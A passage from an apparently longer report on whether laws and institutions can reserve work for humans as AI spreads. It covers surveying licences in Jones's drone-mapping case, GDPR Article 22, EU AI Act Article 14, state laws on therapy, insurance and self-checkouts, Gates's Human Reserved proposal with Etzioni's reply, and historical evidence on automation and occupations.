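Michael Jones, a former welder, taught himself to fly drones and founded 360 Virtual Drone Services in 2017. Nobody objected to his wedding videos, but he ran into trouble when he advertised orthomosaic maps, which combine many overlapping aerial photographs into one image. A single photograph is too distorted to measure from, but points that appear in several can be located by triangulation. A construction company could use such a map to follow changes in elevation or estimate how much gravel is in a pile.

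In December 2018 the state's surveying board told Jones that it was investigating him for surveying without a licence. He stopped developing the mapping business, and in 2021 he sued. His lawyers accepted that the licensing law was valid in general, but argued that maps are speech and that applying the law to his maps violated the First Amendment.

He lost in the trial court in 2023 and again in the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in May 2024. The outcome depended on how strictly the judges had to examine the law. Courts usually apply their strictest test to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Wynn, writing for all three judges, held that this law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally. The state therefore had to show only that the restriction was "sufficiently drawn" to protect a substantial interest, and the court found that it had.

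The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on April 20, 2026, along with a similar one from California. Jones's company asked the Court to reconsider, relying on *Chiles v. Salazar*, according to MG+M's *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment* (2026). In *Chiles*, the Court had just ruled against a Colorado law on what counsellors may say to minors about sexual orientation and gender identity. The company argued that North Carolina was likewise controlling what it could say and show to customers. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for June 15 records that the justices refused this request too, which ended the case and left the Fourth Circuit's ruling in place. A refusal to hear a case does not mean that the justices agree with the ruling, so they could still take up the question in another case.

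Rinehart cites the trial court's decision as evidence that courts have not been keen to automate licensed work, but the case was narrower than that. It concerned a man using a drone, and nobody asked the judges whether a machine could hold a licence or whether Jones's maps were accurate enough. The case does show that having cheap technology to make a map does not give an unlicensed person the right to sell it. The reserved activity is also narrower than the statute's wording suggests. During the lawsuit, the board said it would not act against maps without measurable information or marketing photographs with approximate property lines, so Jones could sell images of land as long as they did not provide measurements.

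### What licences leave open to machines

North Carolina lets unlicensed people do surveying work as employees or assistants if a licensed surveyor is in responsible charge. A surveyor can also use software. If Jones's company had employed a licensed surveyor to take charge of the maps, drones and computers could have done most of the measuring and drawing. The licensing requirement stops a machine from working alone, but it lets a machine do nearly all the work under a surveyor.

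Licences also mostly restrict what people do for others. In American federal courts, a lawyer must sign every motion, but a party without a lawyer signs her own. Someone with Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyer could let it write the motion and file it under her own name. Rinehart's objection applies fully to companies, which can appear in federal court only through a lawyer, and to people who want someone else to handle the case. Speaking in court is harder to automate. In *Law Jobs*, Taylor Poppe mentions that Joshua Browder, head of the legal technology company DoNotPay, proposed that a defendant fight a traffic ticket with help from an AI assistant, a plan that ended after threats of jail.

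It is also unclear how licensing boards can enforce their rules against a chatbot. In the Marketplace interview *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), the Vanderbilt law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth gives the example of a contract for funeral services. If an unlicensed person wrote such contracts for customers, the state bar could order that person to stop. When ChatGPT writes one, either the user who asked for it or the company that made the model might be responsible, and Allensworth thinks it is hard to know whom to sue.

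Small companies are easier to stop. Allensworth describes a programmer in Tennessee who sold schools and hospitals a system that recognized the faces of people who should not be on the premises. The state board for alarm installers decided that this was close enough to installing alarms to require a licence. Getting one would have taken months, and his competitors caught up. So a licensing law can keep a specialized start-up out of a field while people freely use a general chatbot for the same kind of work.

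A licence does not fix how many occupations share the reserved work. Taylor Poppe compared law and medicine in American census records. The census listed one legal occupation in 1880, lawyer, and only two in 1990, lawyer and judge. Over the same period the number of medical occupations grew from four to twenty-five, as nurses, therapists and technicians took on defined parts of the work. Census categories are crude and medicine is the larger field, but Taylor Poppe attributes part of the difference to bans on practising law without a licence, combined with a broad definition of legal advice. Some states have begun to let people who are not lawyers, and in some cases software, give legal advice.

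### How many workers hold a licence

About 35 million people, or 21.6 percent of employed Americans, held an occupational license in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The figure comes from a household survey and has hardly changed since 2018, when it was 21.8 percent.

Published estimates of the share of workers with a licence range from a fifth to a quarter, partly because some include certifications. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certifications and licenses*, a certification comes from a private body and, unlike a licence, gives no legal authority to work in an occupation. A certificate may help a project manager get a job, for example, but the law doesn't require one. Counting everyone who has either a licence or a certification raises the 2025 figure to 24.0 percent,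 or about a quarter. The bureau's *Will I need a license or certification for my job?* notes that some states call a teacher's licence a certification, but the bureau counts it as a licence.

Other estimates are of the workers who *need* a licence. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours less licensing, puts them at 25 percent in 2020, up from 5 percent in 1960, and Marketplace cites the National Conference of State Legislatures for about one job in four. The household survey suggests a lower number, because some people keep a licence they do not use, such as a lawyer who now runs a restaurant. In 2018, 87 percent of licence holders said their job required it. If that share still holds, about 19 percent of workers both have a licence and need it, so Rinehart's "around a fifth" is closer to the official data than a quarter is. The 19 percent includes some people whose employer, rather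 than the law, requires the licence, but it leaves out people who forget to mention a licence in the survey.

Licences are concentrated in a few fields.

| Occupational group | Share with a licence, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 71.3% |
| Legal | 59.8% |
| Education and libraries | 48.3% |
| Construction and extraction | 16.3% |
| Sales | 14.7% |
| Office and administrative support | 8.9% |
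| Computer and mathematical | 6.4% |

The work that Gates expects AI to take over first, such as sales, customer support and software engineering, is mostly in the groups with the smallest shares of licence holders. These shares don't measure how many jobs the licences would save.

### Courts and public office

Constitutions and statutes reserve public offices for people more firmly than licences reserve trades. A member of the US House of Representatives must be a person who is at least 25, has been a citizen for seven years and is an inhabitant of the state they represent. A federal juror must be an adult citizen who has lived in the district for a year. An AI system cannot meet such conditions, and for members of Congress only a constitutional amendment could change them. But the conditions apply only to the office itself. The House has 435 voting members, and the conditions do not require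 a human to draft their bills or answer their letters.

Judges can also use software as long as the decision remains theirs. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin man objected that the judge who sentenced him had seen a computer program's estimate of his risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court allowed such scores but held that they could not determine the sentence, and that the judge had to give other reasons for it. The judge therefore has to think about the defendant, not just sign the sentence. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the score decided the sentence and the judge found the reasons afterwards.

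Officials below that level have less protection. Since 2017, German administrative law has allowed fully automatic decisions, but only if another law permits them and the official would have no discretion or room for judgement. A computer can therefore issue a tax assessment that follows from fixed rules, but the provision does not let it decide whether a family's hardship justifies an exception. This legal line resembles the one economists once drew between routine and non-routine tasks, except that it does not move as AI improves.

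### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's general rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers refusing someone a mortgage, for example, but not recommending a film.

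A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give her own view, contest the result and demand that a human step in. For example, with invented numbers, if a bank automated 100,000 loan decisions on either of these two grounds and 2 percent of applicants contested theirs, its staff would have to review 2,000 cases, and the other 98,000 would remain fully automated.

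A company that cannot use an exception needs a human in the decision, and guidelines from European data protection authorities say that person must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to give someone a contract.

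The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would have clarified that a company may automate a decision under the article's exceptions even if a human could have made it. The member states' first compromise draft dropped this change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that had opposed the change and welcomed its removal. Member states settled their position on the whole package on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but negotiations over the final text were still to come. NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* notes that the existing rules remain in force until the EU adopts a final text.

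### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The article's purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not jobs. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

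Article 14 requires people to oversee the system, but they don't have to do the work themselves or, in general, approve each result. One trained person could therefore oversee a system that handles thousands of applications. The exception is software that uses faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

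None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, from December 2, 2027, and to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

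An employer that screens job applicants with AI will then have to comply with both articles. One trained employee who can overrule the software may be enough for Article 14, but Article 22 applies to the decision on each applicant. If the software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the other 100 applications, no human has considered the 900. The employer would probably need one of the three exceptions to reject them lawfully.

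## New laws and proposals to keep jobs human

Since 2025, several American states have passed laws with AI or other automation in mind, and Bill Gates has proposed that societies decide in general which work to keep for people.

### Gates's Human Reserved proposal

Gates made the proposal in an August 26, 2026 essay, "The turbulent AI era is here. The choices we make now are critical," according to TechRepublic's *Bill Gates Says Some Jobs Should Be Off-Limits to AI* (2026). He calls the work that societies would keep for people "Human Reserved" because the phrase reminds him of nature reserves, "where we could put buildings and roads, but we choose not to," as quoted in HRD's *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work*.

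The usual reason for keeping a human in the loop is that AI makes mistakes. Redmond Channel Partner points out that this reason weakens as AI improves, whereas Gates's proposal is meant for machines that do the work better than people.

Bill Gates gives two reasons for reserving some work for people. One is that the work is deeply personal. In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (Gates, 2026), he describes the caregivers who looked after his father, who died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. They knew when his father was hungry even if he could not tell them. Gates thinks no robot could or should have done this work. He also thinks a robot should not tell a patient that she has an incurable disease, although this would be technically possible. In an interview with Axios, he added childcare and jury service. American law already reserves jury service for people.

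The other reason for reserving jobs for people is economic, since machines might displace many workers who could not realistically find other work. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, Gates gives the example of a 55-year-old who has worked in construction all his life and would not find a job in elder care fulfilling.

Gates told Axios that some work might stay human forever, while other jobs would be protected temporarily for people too late in their careers to start again. Temporary protection is hard to design if it covers a whole occupation. Suppose a country reserves bricklaying for twelve years, until today's 55-year-olds retire at 67. If young people keep joining the trade, many 35-year-old bricklayers will want an extension when the protection ends. To prevent that, the government would have to close the trade to newcomers or protect the older workers individually. Gates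 also suggests phasing AI into some jobs over years or decades. In education and mental health care, he would allow AI as long as a human stays in charge.

He told Axios that, in a "very extreme form" of the idea, 40 percent of jobs might be Human Reserved at first, and that he could not get any higher. He told GeekWire that he reached that figure partly by assuming shorter workdays and earlier retirement, so those jobs would account for less than 40 percent of today's work. If people in them worked 30 hours a week instead of 40, they would do only 30 percent of the hours that everyone works now.

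Gates leaves open who would decide what to reserve, by what criteria, and how to stop companies from using robots anyway. He wants elected officials and the public to settle these questions, not AI companies. Countries might choose differently. For example, Japan has too few young caregivers and might welcome robots in elder care.

He also asks what would happen to trade if one country allowed robots to make something and another did not. This is mostly a problem for jobs reserved on economic grounds. A caregiver has to be where the patient is, but a country that reserved factory work for people would have to keep out cheaper goods from automated factories abroad or lose the jobs anyway.

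No government had adopted a Human Reserved framework by late August 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Human reserved’*.

### Etzioni's reply

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Gates in GeekWire, calling Human Reserved Gates's "best idea but his most privileged one." He accepts the first ground, agreeing that a robot should not deliver the news of an incurable disease. He rejects the second, arguing that keeping workers in their jobs just because they have nowhere else to go protects those jobs only for a while and makes the service more expensive. He would rather pay for retraining and top up the wages of people who end up in worse-paid jobs.

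Etzioni's main objection concerns care, where he thinks there is a good case for using humans but too few of them to do the work. Home health and personal care aides in the United States earn a median of $34,900 a year, by his figures, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects roughly 765,000 openings for them every year through 2034. He thinks low pay keeps the jobs coming open. A third of home care aides are immigrants, so stricter immigration enforcement could make the shortage worse. Etzioni notes that Gates's father had human caregivers because someone could afford them. If the law reserved care for people during a shortage, the caregivers would go to the families who could pay most.

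The cost of constant care supports his view. Covering all 168 hours in a week takes the equivalent of 4.2 full-time aides per patient, which costs about $147,000 a year at the median wage, before taxes and agency fees.

The number of openings is weaker evidence of a shortage, because the bureau also counts openings that arise when workers leave the occupation and need to be replaced. An occupation that people often quit will have many openings even if employers fill them quickly. The shortage might also ease if Gates is right about the future, since many people who had lost office jobs would be looking for work. Etzioni argued nine years ago that displaced workers should move into caregiving, but he thought raising pay enough to attract them would take substantial funding.

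Etzioni now proposes paying enough aides for the hours that need a person and using machines for the rest. His example is Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old who lives alone on the coast of Washington state. An AI companion called ElliQ talks to her about eight times a day and encourages her to drink water and keep moving. Etzioni sits on ElliQ's board, so he has an interest in the proposal.

Gates could probably accept ElliQ, since he allows for a mix of people and machines in some fields. A robot that could help Worrell to the bathroom at night is a harder case. If the law reserved that task for people and she could not afford a night aide, she would have no help.

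### Taxing tokens and robots

Gates would also tax robots and AI tokens, the small units of text that AI companies usually charge for. He argues that the tax system favours machines over workers, and that governments will collect less income tax just as more people need help. The tax would slow the replacement of workers a little and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net, though he would try to spare uses that make medicine and education cheaper.

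Gates also proposed a robot tax in 2017, and said governments should be willing to slow automation somewhat while they found out which transition programmes worked (World Economic Forum, 2017). Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, recalls that former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers called that tax "protectionism against progress." Robert Seamans of New York University warned that it would discourage investment and, where robots help workers produce more, reduce hiring and wage growth. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, opposes the new version (Fortune, 2026), but a token tax has gained some support, including on Wall Street (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Gates concedes that his tax would be inefficient but thinks a society made richer by AI could afford it.

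Taxing robots like workers would not protect many jobs by itself. American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages, so Gates's $20-an-hour worker costs $21.53. The same rate would raise the cost of his $10-an-hour robot to $10.77, still about half the cost of the worker. A tax would have to roughly double the robot's cost to protect this worker. At the payroll rate, it would change an employer's decision only where the two costs were already close.

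Etzioni supports the robot tax but not the token tax. He argues that tokens measure how much a model is used rather than how many people it displaces. A class learning calculus with an AI tutor might use more tokens than a model that replaces a call centre of 40 people. Tokens also get cheaper. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. And companies could avoid the tax by running models on their own computers or buying access from a country without one.

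How strong the price objection is depends on how the tax works. A 10 percent tax would have fallen from $2 to 0.7 cents per million tokens over those two years, so use would have had to grow about 280-fold to keep revenue steady. A fixed tax of $1 per million tokens would not have shrunk, but it would have risen from 5 percent of the price to about 14 times the price, giving companies a strong reason to avoid it. A robot tax is harder to avoid because a warehouse robot has to be where the work is done.

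### What the new state laws forbid

The laws that American states passed in 2025 and 2026 are much narrower than Gates's proposal, and most still allow AI to do a good deal of the work.

| Law | What machines may not do | What they may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, therapy | Talk with clients as a therapist would, decide on treatment, detect emotions | Scheduling, billing and notes; draft treatment plans for a therapist's approval |
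| Illinois, community colleges | Replace the teacher as a course's only source of instruction | Help the teacher with the course |
| Oregon, nursing | Use any of eight nursing titles | Any task that other laws allow |
| Alabama and Washington, health insurance | Refuse care as medically unnecessary | Approve requests, recommend refusals |
| Rhode Island, grocery stores | Run more than three self-checkouts per staffed checkout in the daytime | Run any number at night |

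The therapy law, the Illinois General Assembly's 2025 *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, comes closest to reserving an activity in Gates's sense. It bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but need the client's written consent before using it with a recorded or transcribed session.

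The act reserves the conversation itself, including offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. It therefore protects more work than a rule that only requires a signature, because it prevents one therapist from overseeing a thousand chatbots that talk to clients. Suppose a therapist spends 25 hours a week with clients and 15 on notes and billing. If AI did all the paperwork, she could see clients for 40 hours, and the state would need at most 37.5 percent fewer therapists for the same number of sessions.

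But the act does not apply to religious counselling, support from people with similar experiences, or self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. It also defines therapeutic communication as taking place in a "clinical or professional setting," so it probably doesn't cover someone telling a general chatbot about her divorce. Therapists could therefore still lose clients to AI.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201*, in force since January 2026, requires a qualified person to teach each community college course and explicitly lets that person use AI. It does not limit students per teacher or set minimum hours. A college could perhaps put 500 students in one course, with AI doing most of the teaching and marking, and still comply.

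Oregon's law, *House Bill 2748* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2025), protects even less, because it only bars a "nonhuman entity" from using titles such as registered nurse or nurse practitioner. A hospital could have software question patients and monitor them overnight, as long as it did not call the software a nurse and the licensing rules allowed it. Nieubuurt (2025), in *HB 2748 Staff Measure Summary*, lists the risk of confusing patients among the issues that legislators discussed, and notes that a separate rule requires a licence or certificate to practise nursing. Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025) still includes the Oregon law among those that restrict the use of AI to replace people. Washington's legislature passed a bill similar to Oregon's in 2026, according to its *House Bill Report*.

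### Insurance refusals

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before a treatment. Four states passed laws in 2025 to stop insurers from using AI to refuse these requests, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more laws on insurers' use of AI.

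The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) is typical. It requires a physician or another competent health professional to decide whether to refuse, delay or change a treatment on grounds of medical necessity. AI may still assess requests if it uses the patient's own history and does not rely on data about groups. Under the Washington law described in Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), insurers may let AI approve requests under certain conditions, but a licensed provider must review a refusal. Arizona's law applies whether or not AI is involved. The American Medical Association notes that a medical director there must review every such refusal and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

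These laws require a doctor's time only for refusals, so the amount of human work they protect depends on how often insurers refuse. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests a year, each takes a doctor ten minutes to review, and AI recommends refusing 10,000. A doctor would need about 1,670 hours to review those 10,000, roughly a working year, and ten times as long to review every request. The laws also give insurers a small reason to approve cheap treatments, since approvals don't require a doctor.

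It may be hard to tell whether the doctor really makes the decision. Alabama's law sets no minimum time for a review, and an insurer can show that it complies by having a representative attest to it. The state can fine an insurer up to $5,000 or suspend its right to do business, but only for violations frequent enough to suggest a general practice.

### Staffed checkouts in Rhode Island

The laws on therapy and insurance are meant to protect patients, so their supporters would have less reason to keep them if AI became clearly safer than people. Rhode Island's law on grocery self-checkouts is meant partly to protect jobs. One of its sponsors, Megan Cotter, said "this is a jobs issue" at the signing ceremony, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026). She and her co-sponsor also mentioned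 customers, especially elderly ones, who struggle with the machines.

Starting January 1, 2027, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) will require grocery stores to keep one staffed checkout open for every three self-checkouts in operation, except before 8 a.m., after 8 p.m. and during emergencies or severe weather. Employees may not have other duties while they watch the self-checkouts. A store that replaced four cashiers with three machines and an attendant would also have to keep one cashier, so two of the four jobs would remain.

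The daily fine is lower than the cost of complying. The first violation brings only a warning, and later ones cost the store four hours of a clerk's wages per day, up to $500. At $20 an hour, the fine is $80, while staffing one more checkout from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. costs $240. But a store cannot safely keep paying the fine instead of complying, because after 30 days' notice its failure to comply also breaks the state's law on deceptive trade practices.

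A store could also avoid the rule by using cameras to record what shoppers take and charging them automatically. The act defines self-checkout as a process in which shoppers scan, bag and pay for their purchases, so it might not apply if nobody scans anything. The act also doesn't stop customers from ordering groceries online.

Rhode Island is the first state with a law on self-checkout staffing. *From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026) reports that three Californian cities had already passed similar ordinances, which require one employee to watch every three self-checkouts. Similar bills in Connecticut and Washington failed in 2026.

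Bloomberg Government found in October 2025 that few bills to prevent job losses had passed state legislatures and that governors had vetoed some of those. For example, bills that would have required human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles failed in California and Colorado.

### Rules that protect the worker

Other rules protect current employees without reserving any task for humans. An appellate court in Hangzhou, China, ruled that a company may not dismiss workers because it has adopted AI, according to TechTarget's *Bans on AI layoffs*. Chinese law allows layoffs when a business faces circumstances beyond its control, and the court held that adopting AI is the company's own choice. Chinese courts generally do not have to follow one another's rulings, so other courts could decide differently.

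The Hangzhou ruling would let a company give all of a worker's tasks to AI, as long as it did not dismiss her for that reason, and leave her job unfilled when she retired. If a tenth of the staff left each year and nobody replaced them, only about 35 of every 100 jobs would remain after ten years, even with no dismissals. Such a rule could help Gates's 55-year-old construction worker, but it would not help a young person looking for a first job. Etzioni thinks most of the damage so far has come from jobs that employers never advertise.

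Employers can also give a reason other than AI for a dismissal. Since 2025, New York has asked companies to disclose whether AI or automation caused a mass layoff. By October of that year, none had reported that AI did, according to Bloomberg Government. A ban on AI layoffs might not stop employers from cutting workers' pay or moving them to worse jobs, according to TechTarget, and companies could move office work to places without such a ban.

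Weaker rules only give workers time to prepare. Canada has required notice and consultation before technological job losses since 1973, but according to Canadian HR Reporter, this covers only federally regulated employers, which employ about 6 percent of the workforce. A California bill, SB 951, proposed requiring 60 days' notice.

Union contracts can protect both workers and their tasks, but only at employers that sign them. Hollywood writers won a contract in 2023 that barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI. In 2025, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract that bans fully automated terminals and runs until 2030. California's legislature passed a bill to discourage the automation of dock work, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

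## What past automation did to occupations

Gates's proposal assumes that machines could leave many people with no other work to go to. In the past, machines almost never eliminated an entire occupation, but they often left few people in it or lowered its pay.

### Occupations that disappeared

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census up to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mostly because of automation. Automatic elevators existed by 1900, but Americans took another five decades to become comfortable with them, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*.

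In the same article, Bessen counts 32 occupations that ended because demand for the service fell, such as boarding-house keeper, and five that technology made obsolete, such as telegraph operator. He does not treat obsolescence as automation, because no machine took over the telegraph operator's tasks. Operators still lost their work to a new technology, because people stopped sending telegrams.

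The count also covers occupations, not workers, so an occupation stays on the list even if only a few people still work in it, whether because some customers want the service or because a law requires a person to provide it. The census never dropped farming as an occupation, although hardly any Americans still work on farms.

Bessen argues that machines nearly always automate only part of an occupation, and that this can raise employment. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. Mills then had to sell fifty times as much cloth to keep the same number of weavers. They sold even more, because cloth became cheap and people wanted a great deal of it.

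His modern example is the bank teller. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and from 2000 the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2 percent a year. The example can support either side of the debate, depending on the end year chosen, because branches and teller jobs both later declined. The number of bank branches peaked in 2010 at more than 90,000 and then fell by about 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has dropped by nearly 30 percent since 2010, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects another 13 percent fall between 2025 and 2035. Cash machines did one of the teller's tasks, but banking by phone let customers avoid the branch altogether.

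Bessen also compared occupations statistically and estimated that those with average computer use grew about 1.7 percent a year faster than they would have without computers, partly by taking work from other occupations in the same industry. Graphic designers with publishing software, for example, replaced typesetters. After subtracting such losses, the gain was 0.45 percent a year. These are associations, and employers may have bought more computers for occupations that were growing anyway. Jobs tended to be lost in badly paid occupations and added in well-paid ones, so many workers would have needed new skills to switch.

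### Displacement and new work

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe automation as having two opposing effects on the demand for labour (summarized in Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026, *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago). Displacement lowers demand, while reinstatement raises it again when new tasks appear that suit people better than machines. The net effect depends on whether enough new tasks appear.

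Suppose, with invented numbers, that people do 80 of an economy's 100 tasks and that customers spend the same amount on each. Workers then receive 80 percent of all income. If machines take over ten of the workers' tasks, the workers' share falls to 70 percent. Adding ten new tasks for people raises it only to 73 percent, because people then do 80 of 110 tasks. But if output has also grown by a tenth, workers' total pay returns to its original level.

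Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that automation partly offsets the job losses it causes, because firms have a reason to find new uses for workers when it leaves more of them available.

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) found in *New Frontiers* that most Americans now work in specialties that appeared after 1940. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, put the share at about 60 percent in 2018. *New Frontiers* measured new work by comparing successive editions of a Census Bureau index of about 30,000 job titles, which staff use to classify the job descriptions people write on the bureau's forms. Staff add new titles as they come across them. "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018.

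This figure can make the change look larger than it was, because many of the new titles are specialized versions of older work. People cared for their nails before 1940, for example. The change was also slow. If it happened at a steady rate, the older specialties' share of employment shrank by about 1.2 percent a year, or 11 percent in a decade. New work would have to appear much faster than that to offset job losses as rapid as those Amodei expects. Until 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then, most has been in highly paid professions, with a smaller part in low-paid services.

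Automation does not necessarily create new work either. The study compared the wording of American patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. It classed a patent as augmenting if it resembled what an occupation produces, as a method for strengthening fingernails does for nail technicians, and as automating if it resembled the tasks workers do, as a mail-processing machine does for mail handlers. New job titles appeared where augmenting patents were common, while automating patents led to no new titles and reduced employment. Workers displaced by one invention therefore depend on other inventions, or on growing demand, to create new work. The harm from automating patents also seems to have grown over the last four decades while the benefit from augmenting ones has not, though Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too rough to be sure.

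### Telephone operators

In 1920, about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators, and their main employer, AT&T, was the country's largest employer. Operators connected each local call by plugging wires into a switchboard. On a dial telephone, turning the dial moved switches at the exchange that connected the call without an operator.

A telephone company could switch an exchange to dialling in a few minutes after two or three years of preparation, which makes the effects of the switch unusually easy to isolate. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities of up to 100,000 people that switched before 1940 with cities that did not. The number of young women working as operators fell at once by 50 to 80 percent after a switch.

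Feigenbaum and Gross followed the operators themselves from one census to the next, using family trees that genealogists had put online to trace the many who had married and changed their names. Ten years later, women who had been operators in a city that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been. Most operators left within ten years anyway, so this was about a third of those who would have stayed. Women over 25, for whom the job was more often a career, did worst, and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Former operators who did have jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

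According to a 1933 government report on 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities, 18 were back at the telephone company a year later and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, for example in shops, offices and restaurants. The other 27 had no new job. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and earned less afterwards.

Young women who entered the labour market later did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because they became typists, secretaries and waitresses instead. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which fits the idea that firms find new uses for plentiful workers. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that local wages fell, although wage data from the period are limited. But in manufacturing cities and in places where the Depression had weakened demand, the losses seem to have outweighed the new jobs.

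National figures don't show most of this. The telephone network was still growing, so the number of operators in the United States rose from 140,000 in 1920 to about 194,000 in 1940. The work that remained, such as long-distance and emergency calls, required experience. Young, white, American-born women fell from 69 percent of the telephone industry's operators in 1920 to 28 percent in 1940, so a common first job had mostly closed to beginners even as the occupation grew. Telephone operators still exist, so Bessen's count of occupations lost to automation does not include them.

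The replacement of telephone operators with dial exchanges is good evidence that a local economy can absorb the loss of a large occupation within a generation. But it removed only about 2 percent of young women's jobs, at a time when offices were hiring, and the exchanges could not do office work such as typing. AI might take over call-centre jobs and, at the same time, the office jobs those workers would otherwise move into.

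### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

The dial telephone exchange took over nearly everything a local operator did. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast this with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists, who would spend the time saved on other work and might even be in greater demand. Most automation falls between these extremes, and its effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over.

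Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk who both did a lot of routine work around 1980. Over the next four decades, computers took over much of that work. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39 percent while their number fell 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13 percent while their number rose 175 percent.

Accounting software took over the easy part of accounting clerks' work, such as filing and basic arithmetic. The clerks who remained spent their time on difficult problems, such as accounts that did not match. Fewer people could do this work, and those who could were able to ask for higher pay. Scanners and stock systems took over the hard part of inventory clerks' work, which was keeping track of goods and working out prices. The remaining work was mostly counting and shelving, which many more people could do, and competition among them held wages down.

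Autor and Thompson measured how much expertise 303 occupations required from 1980 to 2018. They counted a task as expert if describing it takes specialized vocabulary. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent and its employment tended to fall.

The supply of qualified workers cannot fully explain why the number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, because a 13 percent drop in pay would hardly persuade employers to hire that many more. Online shopping must have raised demand as well. Autor and Thompson mention Amazon's huge growth in warehouse jobs and accept that changes in demand operate alongside changes in expertise.

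The same AI tool can therefore help some workers in an occupation and harm others. A senior software engineer may earn more when AI writes the routine code, because she has more time for design. A junior engineer may earn less, because writing that code was the expert part of the job. An exposure score based only on how many tasks AI can do would not show this difference.

### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

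The best-known forecast of automation is Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate, which first appeared in 2013, that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk. Enough time has passed to compare it with what happened.

Frey and Osborne thought three engineering bottlenecks still limited what machines could do. The first was perception and manipulation, such as finding and handling oddly shaped objects in a cluttered room. The others were creative intelligence, needed for original work, and social intelligence, needed for persuading or negotiating.

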